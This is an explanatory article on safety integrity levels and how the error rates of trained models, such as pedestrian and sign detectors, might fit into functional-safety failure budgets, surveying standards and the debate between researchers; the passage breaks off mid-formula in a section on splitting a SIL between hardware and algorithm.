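# Machine learning error rates and safety integrity level failure budgets

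## Safety integrity levels and the failure budget

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4 that engineers assign to a safety function, an action that a system must perform to prevent or limit a specific hazard. Examples include shutting a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high and braking a train for an obstacle. Each grade limits how often the function may fail dangerously and sets rules for specifying, building and checking it. The grades come from IEC 61508, a standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998 and revised in 2010. Process plants, railways, machine builders and carmakers follow either IEC 61508 or a standard derived from it.

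The ceiling on dangerous failures works as a budget. A safety function usually depends on several parts, any of which can fail, so engineers divide the budget among them. They developed this method for equipment that breaks, but one of the parts may now be a trained model, such as one that detects people in camera images. The main thing developers know about such a model is its error rate, the share of test cases it gets wrong. Safety engineers disagree on whether the error rate belongs in the budget and, if so, how to include it.

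### From a hazard to a SIL

The analysis begins with the equipment and its ordinary controls, without any added protection. Specialists list what could go wrong. In process plants they usually do this in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a workshop in which they pair quantities such as flow or pressure with guidewords such as "more", "less" and "reverse", and ask what would cause each deviation and what it would lead to. For each serious event, they estimate how often it would happen without protection and divide that by the frequency the company or the regulator will tolerate. The result is the risk reduction factor, which is the amount of protection the plant needs.

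Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a lecture text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), gives the example of a tank whose outlet valve closes by mistake about once a year, causing pressure to build up. The tolerable frequency of overpressure is once in 1,000 years, so protection has to reduce it by a factor of 1,000. A mechanical relief valve provides a factor of 10, leaving a factor of 100 for an electronic shutdown function, which may therefore fail no more than 1 in 100 times it is needed. That rate is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen chooses SIL 2, the stricter level. The relief valve has no SIL because IEC 61508 covers only electrical, electronic and programmable equipment.

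A tank can overpressure for several reasons. In a layers of protection analysis (LOPA), engineers list each cause in its own row, multiply its frequency by the failure probability of every relevant safeguard, and add up the rows. If the total is too high, they add a safety function and set its required failure probability low enough to make the total acceptable. Where people work close to machinery, analysts also estimate how often someone is in the danger zone and how likely that person is to get clear in time. CENELEC's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2024) includes both among its parameters.

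IEC 61508 states the ceiling in two forms:

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand (PFD) | Dangerous failures per hour (PFH) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

PFD is the average probability that the function fails on demand. It applies in low-demand mode, where demands average less than one a year, as with the tank. PFH is the average frequency of dangerous failures, and it applies to functions that act more often or run continuously. In *Concepts and Requirements*, Lundteigen and Rausand translate SIL 2 into fewer than one failure in 100 demands, or fewer than one in 100 years of operation, taking a year as roughly 10,000 hours. The two columns match at the boundary between the modes. A function that fails on 1 in 100 demands and meets one demand a year allows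 one hazardous event in 100 years, which is about 10⁻⁶ per hour.

Railway signalling depends on SIL 4, which some other industries rule out because they think it unrealistic to build and run anything that reliable. Railway engineers call the hourly figure a tolerable hazard rate and use the same bands. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, cite the Copenhagen Metro, where the interlocking (the logic that keeps trains off conflicting routes) has SIL 4 and the door control has SIL 3.

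### Dividing the budget among the parts

Suppose a shutdown function has a PFD budget of 5 × 10⁻³, or one failure in 200 demands, which is in the SIL 2 band. Three parts must all work: a sensor that measures the pressure, a logic unit that compares the reading with a limit, and an actuator (a motorised valve) that stops the flow. An engineer might divide the budget as follows (the figures are illustrative).

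| Part | Dangerous failure | Share of PFD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Reads low while the pressure is high | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Logic unit | Sends no command to close | 0.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Actuator | Valve stays open | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Whole function | Flow continues | 5.0 × 10⁻³ |

The shares add up because of how the failures combine in a fault tree, a diagram that puts the unwanted event at the top, here "flow continues despite high pressure", and links it through logic gates to the failures that could cause it. Any one of the three failures is enough to cause the event, so they meet in an OR gate, and the probability of the event is very nearly the sum of their probabilities. The exact answer is 4.993 × 10⁻³, slightly less than the sum of 5 × 10⁻³, because two parts can fail at once. Engineers ignore the difference because each PFD is so small, as NTNU's teaching slides, *Pålitelighetsanalyse av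 sikkerhetsfunksjoner*, explain. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)*, a manufacturer's guide, adds hourly rates along the chain in the same way and requires the total to stay under the maximum for the SIL.

Parts that back each other up are joined by an AND gate instead. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, give an example with three pressure sensors, of which two must work, one logic unit, and two valves, either of which can stop the flow. The smallest combinations of failures that defeat this system are any two sensors, both valves, or the logic unit alone. If the two valves failed independently, each with a PFD of 3 × 10⁻³, the chance of both being stuck would be around 10⁻⁵, and nearly all of the valve's share of the failure budget would be free for other parts. Independence is a large assumption, however, and Lundteigen (2026),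 in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, gives the example of two shutdown valves with the same undersized actuator, which both fail to close at the same time.

The valve's share depends on its failure rate and its test interval. If hidden dangerous failures occur at a rate of 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and a technician tests the valve once a year, a failure goes unnoticed for half a year on average. The PFD is about half the failure rate times the interval, which is ½ × 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour × 8,760 hours, or about 3 × 10⁻³. Testing twice a year would halve the PFD.

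If a camera and a trained model replace the pressure sensor, their share of the failure budget is still 1.5 × 10⁻³. But wear doesn't cause the model's mistakes, and testing the model every year on the same images would give the same result each time.

### Why hardware gets a number and software gets rules

The standards divide failures by cause. A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation such as corrosion or fatigue. Engineers can't predict when a particular valve will stick, but they can measure the fairly steady rate of failures among a thousand similar valves. A systematic failure comes from a fault already present in the specification, design, manufacture or operating procedures. It recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur, until someone removes the fault. Lundteigen gives the example of a smoke detector installed in the wrong place, which may never detect smoke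 even though nothing is wrong with the device.

Software fails only systematically. Code does not wear out, and a faulty line gives the same wrong result whenever the same conditions reach it. How often it fails therefore depends on how often those conditions occur, which depends on the program's surroundings as much as on the program itself. Once a programmer corrects the fault, the old failure count no longer describes the program. A reliability target would also miss many causes of failure. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that PFD and PFH mainly cover hardware, while the performance of a safety function also depends on errors in its specification, programming, installation and maintenance.

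For software, IEC 61508 prescribes methods, and its requirements become stricter as the SIL rises. Developers must either use a "highly recommended" method or explain why they did not. Strongly typed programming languages, in which the compiler can catch many mistakes, are highly recommended at all four levels. Static analysis, an automatic check of the source code for error-prone constructions, is highly recommended only at SIL 3 and 4. Developers must document each step at every level, with low effectiveness sufficing at SIL 1 and 2 and high effectiveness required at SIL 4. Lundteigen describes the aim as keeping the effect of systematic faults negligible compared with the SIL target. Software built with the prescribed rigour therefore counts as zero in the fault tree and takes up none of the failure budget.

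Even for hardware, the standard requires a minimum level of redundancy in addition to a numerical failure target. The minimum depends on how well engineers understand the device and on what fraction of its failures are either harmless or quickly detected. In Lundteigen's worked case, a SIL 2 function needs a second pressure transmitter because the transmitter is a complex device and only 85% of its failures are harmless or quickly detected. The requirement limits the effect of optimistic failure data, since a low enough assumed failure rate would otherwise make any design look adequate.

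In practice, failures are harder to divide by cause. Lundteigen observes that manufacturers leave systematic failures out of their figures, which come out extremely low, and that many of the failures plants find in operation have systematic causes. Maintenance crews lack the time to trace every failure, so they often repair the device without removing the underlying fault. The fault recurs at irregular intervals, and the plant counts it in the failure rate along with failures from wear. The failure rates in a working budget therefore already include many failures caused by bad design and installation. This is a limited precedent for giving a trained model a number, because the plant's count comes from many devices in service rather than from a laboratory test.

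### The same division in cars and aircraft

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, an adaptation of IEC 61508 for road vehicles. It grades hazards by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Analysts derive the grade from how severe the injury could be, how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation, and whether the driver could still avert the harm. A hazard below ASIL A requires only ordinary quality management. According to Rajaram (2020), writing for the chipmaker Texas Instruments, both standards set numerical limits for random hardware failures but leave systematic failures out of the calculation and address them through rigorous development.

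At ASIL D, the target is fewer than 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures per hour that violate a particular safety goal, such as "no unintended braking". It doesn't limit software errors or cases where a sensor works as designed but still misses something. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) quotes the same figure as the rate at which road vehicles may fail per driving hour, which is too broad a reading.

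A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers that last case, which it calls the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when low sun dazzles a camera or the system fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. It leaves developers to set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk.

Civil aviation pairs a probability limit with a required level of development rigour more explicitly than the other two industries. Safety assessors rate each failure condition by its worst credible effect and give it a quantitative safety objective, an upper limit on its average probability. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, cites 10⁻³ per flight hour for a minor condition, one that slightly reduces safety margins or adds a little to the crew's work. Goldman and Tsotsos give 10⁻⁹ per flight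 hour for key components. The severity rating also sets a development assurance level, which determines how rigorous the development process must be. Hardware has to meet both the safety objective and the assurance level, while software has to meet only the assurance level. Pai notes that the guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software.

Aviation engineers leave errors in conventional software out of their fault trees. Pai, however, includes an entry for a trained sign detector in the fault tree for an aircraft braking aid that warns pilots of "no entry" signs on taxiways. The entry has a budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The justification for including it depends on what a model's error rate measures.

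### What an error rate measures

In the systems discussed here, developers train a model on examples and then freeze it, so the same image always produces the same answer, right or wrong. A machine learning component consists of the frozen model and the processing before and after it, such as a step that waits for several detections before raising an alarm.

To measure a model, developers run it on a test set, a collection of examples with known answers that they kept out of the training. The error rate is the fraction that the model gets wrong. For safety, the miss rate usually matters more. A miss, or false negative, is a failure to report something that is there, and the miss rate counts misses only among the images that do contain the object. False alarms are errors too, but in many safety functions they cost production time and little else. (An emergency stop for no reason on a motorway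 is an obvious exception.)

Since a fixed model never varies, any probability of error has to come from the inputs. Pai writes it as a sum over all possible inputs x:

P(error) = Σ P(x) · e(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of meeting input x in use, and e(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. The error term e(x) is systematic, so all the randomness comes from the distribution P, called the operational profile. The operational design domain (ODD) is a coarser description, which states the conditions in which the designers intend the system to work, such as dry roads below 50 km/h. The operational profile can change a great deal while the system stays inside its ODD.

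A model's overall error rate can depend heavily on its operational profile. Suppose a model misses 0.5% of pedestrians by day and 4% by night. If one pedestrian in ten appears at night, the overall miss rate is 0.85%. In a fleet that meets half its pedestrians at night, the same model misses 2.25%. A pressure sensor also ages faster in some places than in others, but its failure rate seldom depends so directly on what it is measuring.

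A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in testing and the inputs in use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) traces such shifts to three causes. The training data may cover parts of the ODD thinly, or they may come from a simulator that differs from the real world. Cases that were rare in training may also become common in use, as when a hospital that treats many military veterans adopts an imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients. Training favours common cases, so this last kind of shift tends to raise the error rate.

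### From errors per image to failures per hour

Test-set error rates are per image, while failure budgets are per demand or per hour. Some papers compare the two directly. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues compare the 80–99% accuracy that developers typically aim for with the hourly hazard rates of the railway SILs and conclude that the models fall short. Goldman and Tsotsos compare the error rate of the best image classifiers on a standard benchmark, about 1%, with the SIL table, though they grant that many errors would do no harm and that other parts of a car could catch some of them. The conclusion that the models fall short may well be right for most present systems, but these comparisons don't account for the difference in units.

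If a camera delivers 10 images a second to a component with a 1% error rate, the component gets 360 of the 36,000 images wrong every hour. If each error were a dangerous failure, the function would exceed the SIL 2 ceiling of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour by a factor of 360 million. Meeting the ceiling would then take a model that errs on no more than one image in 36 billion, which nobody could build or test.

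Most of the 360 errors do not matter, though. Many occur when the road is empty, or concern an object off to the side, or last for a tenth of a second before the next image puts them right. A dangerous failure needs an occasion on which the function has to act, and a miss that lasts long enough to stop it from acting:

dangerous failures per hour = occasions per hour × probability that the function fails on an occasion

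Suppose an obstacle that calls for emergency braking appears once in 100 hours of driving and stays in view for three seconds, or 30 images. The component misses the obstacle in 1% of images, and the car fails to brake only if the component misses it in all 30. If the component always misses an obstacle in either every image or none, the car fails to brake on 1 occasion in 100. That makes 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, ten times the upper limit for SIL 1. If misses were instead independent between images, the probability of 30 in a row would be 10⁻⁶⁰, which no engineer would believe of any physical system. A 1% miss rate per image is compatible with both of these results and with anything in between.

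Pai's sign detector shows that the acceptable error rate per image can be much higher than the failure budget per operation. The component processes 12 images and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least 6 of them. Assuming that errors in successive images are independent, a miss rate of 10% per image is low enough to meet the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, which allows one missed sign in 5,000 operations.

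Developers can measure the miss rate per image with a test set of unrelated photographs, but they need recordings of the system in use to find out how often an obstacle requires braking and whether the misses are concentrated on the same few obstacles.

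## The view that machine learning errors are design faults and get no failure rate

Many safety engineers would object to the calculations above because they assign a failure rate to something that isn't random. If a frozen model misses a pedestrian in one image, it will miss the same pedestrian every time it gets that image. Under IEC 61508, this is a systematic failure, caused by something in the training data, the labels or the design of the network. On this view, developers should leave the error rate out of the failure budget and treat the model's errors like bugs, preventing what they can, searching for the rest and removing what they find.

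*Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon University textbook, gives the example of an obstacle detector on a driverless train that is right 99.99% of the time but consistently fails to recognise wheelchair users. If one person in 10,000 near the track uses a wheelchair, and the detector misses all of them and nobody else, an analyst could enter 10⁻⁴ in the fault tree, and the figure would be correct as an average. But if the budget allowed 10⁻⁴, a detector that misses every wheelchair user would pass the analysis. Engineers who find a smoke detector in the wrong place move it rather than calculate how often it will miss a fire.

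The same chapter calls reasoning about model errors as chance events "a dangerous path". But it says designers cannot expect to remove every error, and advises them to assume that any single prediction may be wrong.

### The dispute over ordinary software

Engineers argued about failure rates for software before machine learning was used in safety functions, and their standards disagree. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developing a program to a given assurance level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". IEC 61508 also relies mainly on prescribed methods but allows more use of statistics. It recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly at SIL 4, and an optional annex lists how much failure-free use would qualify existing software for each level. For SIL 2 in low-demand mode, the figure is 4,600 demands without a failure, at 99% confidence.

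Daniels and Tudor (2022) defend the aviation position in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They reject the argument that not knowing when the triggering conditions will next arise gives software failures a rate. They point out that many software reliability models treat runs of a program as a Bernoulli process, like repeated tosses of the same coin. Each run either succeeds or fails, and the probability of success never changes. Daniels and Tudor accept the first assumption but give several reasons why the probability does change.

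Programs have memory, so the result of one run can depend on earlier runs. Suppose a program adds one to a counter on every run and gives a wrong output when the counter returns to zero after 65,535. A tester who saw 65,535 correct runs would be very confident in the program, but the next run would be certain to fail.

The conditions in which software runs also change. A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would run without trouble for 35,040 hours and then fail on 29 February 2020. Daniels and Tudor give the real example of the Ariane 5 accident, in which a fairly small change in operating conditions from the earlier Ariane 4 rocket had catastrophic effects on the software's behaviour.

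Defects also cluster. In one numerical library, about 80% of the components had no defects, so finding one defect in a component should make a tester expect more there. Some programs contain hidden functions that normal use never reaches, such as the flight simulator in Excel 97, which opened only after a particular series of keystrokes and a mouse click. An attacker can plant a similar trigger. Finally, running a million copies of a program for an hour each gives a million hours of operation, but no evidence that the program would run for a second hour without failing.

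Daniels and Tudor want developers to rely on rigorous development instead, and they offer two kinds of evidence. The first is the record of civil aviation, which has 27,012 commercial jets in service and nearly 30 years of experience with DO-178B and its successor. In that time, investigators have not attributed the loss of any aircraft in passenger service to software developed to the standard but failing to implement its requirements.

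The second is the progress of formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a program meets its specification. In a 2018 trial at the University of Warwick, three people independently checked six automotive functions in which the organisers had planted 48 errors. One reviewed the designs by hand, one used a commercial checking tool and one used a formal-methods tool. All three found all 48. The formal tool also found a 49th that nobody had planted, and it cut the time by roughly 60–80%, in one case from 52 hours to 10. Tudor's company makes the tool. The trial is better evidence that the tool saves time than that it improves safety, since manual review also found every planted error.

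### Littlewood and Strigini's reply

Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, agree with part of this. They have argued since 1993 that nobody can show before a system enters service that its software meets a target as strict as aviation's 10⁻⁹. But they think Daniels and Tudor don't distinguish between three complaints: that people misuse the statistical method, that its assumptions are false, and that there is too little evidence.

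They class the leap-year example as misuse, which is no reason to abandon statistical evidence. If a program depends on the date, its testers have to sample from all the dates on which it will run, and leaving some out is a textbook mistake. Programs with memory are not a new problem either, since Littlewood and Strigini explained how to test them in 1997 in guidelines for the European Space Agency.

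The assumptions fit some systems well. A nuclear reactor's protection system may face a demand only once a year, so the outcome of one demand should depend little on the outcome of the last, and there are good grounds for treating the failure probability as roughly constant for some time. Where it isn't constant, statistical models can let it vary. Many targets are also modest enough to test. For example, statistical testing eventually demonstrated the target of 10⁻³ failures per demand for the protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station.

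Littlewood and Strigini write that an appeal to 30 years of good service is itself a statistical argument, but a loosely stated one. To make it properly, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most aircraft systems have met the 10⁻⁹ target, and that following DO-178C was the reason. They could then estimate the probability that the next type of aircraft will meet it too. Littlewood and Strigini would welcome such an estimate as one part of a safety argument. They expect that, by itself, it would leave too high a chance of a catastrophic failure during the life of an aircraft type, and that testing and operating experience would have to lower that probability.

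The reply is convincing for ordinary software. Daniels and Tudor object to predicting a program's behaviour from its past behaviour, yet they predict the safety of future programs from the record of earlier ones. That record also leaves out accidents in which the software followed its requirements but the requirements were unsafe. Daniels and Tudor describe several of these. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw, partly because its software was required to hold back the spoilers and thrust reversers until both main landing gear legs registered weight. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software followed its requirements when it pushed the nose down after a sensor failed.

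### How the objections apply to trained models

The objection about memory mostly does not apply to a frozen model that handles each image separately, because it has no counter to overflow. Daniels and Tudor allow that a constant failure probability might be a fair assumption for a simple interlock that stores nothing between runs. The processing after the model may have some memory, but it usually covers only a short sequence of images.

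The objection about changing surroundings is stronger for machine learning. A tester can run a program through all 1,461 dates in a four-year cycle, but nobody can list every street scene a car might encounter. A random sample of recorded driving would give a fair estimate for the places and seasons recorded, but much less evidence about any others. The sampling mistake that Littlewood and Strigini consider elementary is therefore hard to avoid when the input comes from a camera.

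Clustered defects and hidden triggers also have close counterparts in machine learning. The missed wheelchair users are a cluster, which a good average can hide. *Planning for Mistakes* describes an attack that uses a trigger: someone stops a train by putting a sticker on a platform, because the train's detector always mistakes the sticker for an obstacle.

These are good reasons to attach conditions to a model's error rate and to report it separately for different groups of people and different surroundings. They don't show that the model has no error rate, and the usual reply is that the inputs are random even though the model is not. The case for leaving the rate out of the budget therefore depends on whether preventing and removing faults works as well for trained models as it seems to for aircraft software.

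### What the standards require of AI

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has very little on AI. Its list of software architecture techniques includes "artificial intelligence – fault correction", which means using AI to decide how a system should respond to a fault. The standard makes no recommendation for or against this at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards, so developers who use it at those levels have to justify the choice. The entry doesn't cover a model that detects people in camera images.

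According to *Railway Applications*, the working group behind EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, plans an amendment with examples of where AI could be useful, but only in areas that are not safety-critical.

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469), published in January 2024, was the first general guidance. It is a technical report that contains advice and no requirements. It notes that established functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. The report largely accepts the view that a model's errors are systematic. According to the report, engineers already know a great deal about avoiding systematic failures in conventional software, but machine learning relies less on a specification and more on data. It therefore extends the list of measures against systematic failures, and an annex works through how the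 software part of IEC 61508 applies to AI.

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can build class I technology to existing safety standards. Class II technology does not fully comply with those standards, but other known methods can meet the remaining requirements. For class III, nobody has identified a sufficient set of methods. Where direct compliance is impossible, engineers choose the properties they need at each stage, from collecting data to producing outputs, and set acceptance criteria for them. TR 5469 does not exclude numerical evidence, since it includes statistical evaluation among the design measures.

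Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, argues that the description of AI in TR 5469 is too simple. TR 5469 divides an AI system into a model, which holds the knowledge, and an algorithm, which uses the model to produce an output such as a prediction. Since the algorithm resembles ordinary software, existing principles from IEC 61508 can often cover it. Ladkin compares this description with adaptive flight control, in which a neural network alters the commands sent to an aircraft's control surfaces. NASA flew such a system on its NF-15B research aircraft, partly to let pilots fly normally after some control surfaces had stopped working. The network was part of the controller and its output was a command, so a wrong output could endanger the aircraft directly. Ladkin finds it implausible that existing principles could cover such a controller.

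The picture fits a camera-based detector only a little better. The code that runs the network is conventional, and developers can check it in the usual ways, but most of the errors come from the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Ladkin adds that the methods in IEC 61508 do not work for software whose inner workings cannot be analyzed. Statistical methods could in theory fill the gap, but they remain controversial for safety software. Ladkin thinks the main task is to establish whether the model is accurate on the inputs it will receive, but leaves open how to turn the answer into a measure of risk.

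The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the third edition of IEC 61508. Voting on the final text of the edition's general and software parts closed on 13 November 2026. The draft that BSI, the British standards body, opened for comment in 2025 uses the three classes from TR 5469. It applies on its own to class I software, and together with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II software. For class III, the draft applies SILs only to the hardware that runs the software, so a manufacturer could claim a SIL for the processor but not for the model running on it.

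TS 22440 is the work of a joint group of AI and functional safety specialists. Part 1 sets requirements for processes, methods and system architectures, and developers will use it alongside existing safety standards, as DIN's *Artificial intelligence* explains. Part 3, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The new IEC 61508, whose treatment of class II depends on TS 22440, could therefore come out before TS 22440 is complete.

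Neither project appears to give a trained model a failure rate. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists, among the main changes to the general part, a clearer distinction between the SIL that a safety function requires and the "systematic capability" that a component achieves. Systematic capability is a grade from 1 to 4 for how well developers have guarded against systematic failures. According to IEC's list of changes, the new edition of the software part adds requirements for systematic capability 3 and 4 and for repeating tests after a modification, and it moves an existing requirement for failure analysis to the software architecture design stage. A class II model would presumably earn a grade of this kind.

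ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for carmakers in December 2024. It separates random hardware errors and systematic errors from "output insufficiencies", in which an AI component's output is not good enough for safety. Many of a model's misses are output insufficiencies, a category that IEC 61508 lacks and that is close to the SOTIF idea of a hazard without a breakdown. ISO's road vehicles committee proposed new projects in February 2026 for a part on definitions and a part on general requirements, according to ISO/IEC/ITU's *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026).

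### Whether rigorous development reduces a model's errors

Like Daniels and Tudor, Khlaaf (2023) starts from the premise that techniques for random breakdowns will not uncover the design problems behind software failures. But in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf doubts that the established answer, building software more rigorously as the SIL rises, works for machine learning.

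Rigour reduces risk in ordinary software because the design determines the behaviour. If a programmer writes that a train must brake when an obstacle is within 200 metres, a reviewer can read the line and know what the program will do. With a trained model, developers choose the network's structure, the data and the training procedure, but training sets the weights. Khlaaf writes that the design determines how the model learns, "but not what it will learn". A reviewer could approve every line of the training code without knowing whether the detector recognises wheelchair users.

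Khlaaf lists static analysis, formal verification and comprehensive testing among the usual checks that do not carry over to trained models, and describes equivalents as missing or still in development. The existing methods are still worth using on the surrounding code, where a single "not a number" value once caused uncontrolled acceleration. For the model itself, Khlaaf suggests extending the same rigour to the data by tracing where they came from and how they were handled.

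Khlaaf also calls machine learning models non-deterministic, which fits poorly with the rest of the argument. Many language models are non-deterministic in ordinary use, because they sample their words partly at random. A frozen detector is deterministic, but its developers can't tell in advance which inputs it will get wrong. The point about design and behaviour doesn't depend on randomness, so it holds for both kinds of model.

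Leaving model errors out of the budget creates a serious problem. A trained model without a failure rate counts as zero in the fault tree, like conventional software, and zero is the most optimistic figure possible. If a camera and model replaced the pressure sensor in the shutdown function described earlier, only hardware faults in the camera and processor would count against the sensor's 1.5 × 10⁻³, however often the model missed. A supporter of the view can avoid this result without contradiction by refusing to let such a model perform any safety function. This is roughly the draft third edition's position on class III.

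Counting the model's failure rate as zero would require evidence that the prescribed process leads to few dangerous errors. Aircraft software at least has a long service record, although Littlewood and Strigini are right that the record doesn't prove the standard kept dangerous errors rare. Trained models have no comparable record. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, acknowledges that there are no generally agreed norms of good safety practice for AI. It adds that AI methods differ so much from those in the safety standards that developers will need other kinds of safety argument.

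Formal proof, which Daniels and Tudor favour, is unlikely to fill the gap soon. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, and Daniels and Tudor identify poor requirements as the weak point even in aviation. The difficulty is greater for a trained model because it has no specification written in advance, a problem that TR 5469 lists first among those of verification. Developers train a pedestrian detector because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are pedestrians.

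Researchers could still test individual process requirements, such as a minimum number of night-time images. They could train a model with and without the requirement and compare the misses on images that neither version had seen. To test whether a whole standard works, they would need failure records from many systems in service and grounds for believing that the standard made the difference, much like what Littlewood and Strigini asked for with DO-178C. Both kinds of study rely on error rates, so engineers who keep the rate out of the failure budget would still have to measure it to justify their process.

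If developers find that the train's detector misses wheelchair users, they can add pictures of wheelchair users to the training data and retrain the model to correct the fault. A programmer who corrects a line of code can trace which other parts of the program depend on it, but retraining may alter every weight in the network, and the new model may miss people whom the old one detected. The developers therefore have to repeat the whole test and count the misses for every group.

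## The view that machine learning errors can take a share of the budget

Other engineers give the model's misses a separate entry in the fault tree. In the shutdown function described earlier, the camera and the trained model take over the pressure sensor's share of the failure budget, 1.5 × 10⁻³. An engineer might assign 0.5 × 10⁻³ of this to failures of the camera and processor, and the remaining 1.0 × 10⁻³ to the model's misses. The model must then miss no more than one demand in 1,000. If tests show that it misses more, the developers have to improve it or allocate less of the budget to other parts.

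If an engineer gives machine learning errors a share of the failure budget, those errors no longer count as zero, but the engineer is treating systematic failures as if they had a rate. Supporters of this view have to explain where that rate comes from and convert the share of the budget into a miss rate that developers can test.

### How a fixed model gets a failure probability

Pai derives the rate from the inputs, using the earlier sum over the operational profile. If one demand in 1,000 comes in low sun, and a model fails on all of those demands and no others, its failure probability is 10⁻³. Fault tree arithmetic works for any event with a probability, whether the cause is corrosion or bad training data.

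Pai also proves that this probability equals the generalisation error, which is the model's average error on inputs it has not seen before, counting each wrong answer as 1 and each right answer as 0. Developers already estimate it whenever they run a model on a test set, but they can't calculate it exactly because nobody knows the full distribution of the inputs.

Daniels and Tudor objected that a program's failure probability changes from one run to the next. For a network without memory, such as the one in Pai's sign detector, this probability stays constant as long as the distribution of images does. Pai includes blurred and otherwise abnormal images in this distribution. If the model fails on such an image and the developers never considered it, Pai would blame an inadequate description of the operating conditions, much as aviation engineers blame the requirements when conventional software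 can't handle unusual inputs.

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, identify training as a second source of randomness. Braband works for the train maker Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the testing company TÜV Rheinland. They compare machine learning to fitting a straight line through a set of points. A different sample of points would give a slightly different line, and a system that relied on the line would then make some different decisions. They conclude that an AI system can be predicted only statistically, and that its errors should therefore use up part of the budget for random dangerous failures.

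If the randomness is in the inputs, two trains with the same detector will usually fail at different times, because they meet different scenes. If it is in the training sample, an unlucky sample affects every train with that detector for as long as the model stays in service.

### Why the target for a whole function covers design faults

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, justify the model's share by considering the safety function as a whole. The standards set a target for how often the function may fail. Engineers currently count only random faults against this target, but systematic faults also contribute to the function's actual failure rate. Developers try to avoid and remove systematic faults, yet some remain and become active in use. Kläs and colleagues propose forecasting how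 often that will happen and counting the forecast against the target. They consider this especially reasonable for trained models, which are likely to retain faults and for which good estimation techniques exist.

The tank described earlier supports their argument. Its shutdown function has to work 99 times in 100 to keep overpressure down to once in 1,000 years. If a model in that function missed one demand in 20, the tank would overpressure about once in 200 years even if the hardware never broke. The factor of 100 from the hazard analysis applies whatever causes the function to fail, so leaving a known cause out of the budget makes the tank less safe than the analysis requires.

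Kläs and colleagues illustrate the method with a component that looks for stop signs. A dangerous failure occurs when the component misses a sign and gives no warning that it might be wrong. The developers must show with 99.99% confidence that the probability of such a failure is at most 0.002. They test the component on 100,000 images that each contain a stop sign. A component exactly at the limit would miss 200 of them on average, but it might do better by luck, so the developers have to find fewer than 149 misses to reach the required confidence.

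Mistakes in the test data make the requirement stricter. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, each wrong label could hide a dangerous miss, and the limit falls from 149 to 64. A monitor that flags doubtful outputs works in the other direction. In the example, the monitor catches 85 of 200 dangerous misses, and after an allowance for chance Kläs and colleagues credit it with catching 30%. The component could then miss about 0.29% of signs instead of 0.2%, provided that the rest of the car responds safely to the warnings. (Their full formula also has a term for use outside the tested conditions.)

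Kläs and colleagues require developers to meet the target and also to reduce faults "as low as reasonably practicable", a common principle in safety law and engineering. They add this second requirement because, for some functions, a generous target would let developers stop too early. Their example is a device that warns of an operator's mistake, where the risk is so low that until now people have accepted it without any warning. Even an unreliable warning would be an improvement, so the target could be much less demanding than those in IEC 61508.

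The second requirement partly answers the objection about the train detector that misses every wheelchair user. The detector's average miss rate of 10⁻⁴ might satisfy the target, but the developers would still have to correct the fault if they found it and could reasonably fix it.

### Splitting a SIL between hardware and algorithm

Braband and Schäbe work out the split for a very simple classifier. It measures one quantity, X, and sorts objects into "left" and "right". The values of X follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) in each group, with a lower average for the left group. The classifier chooses "left" if X is at or below a boundary z, and "right" if X is above it. Suppose the dangerous mistake is to classify a left object as right. Its probability is

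α = 1 − Φ((z − m) / σ)

where m is the average of the left group, σ is its standard deviation, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. In words, α is the share of left objects that fall on the wrong side of the boundary.

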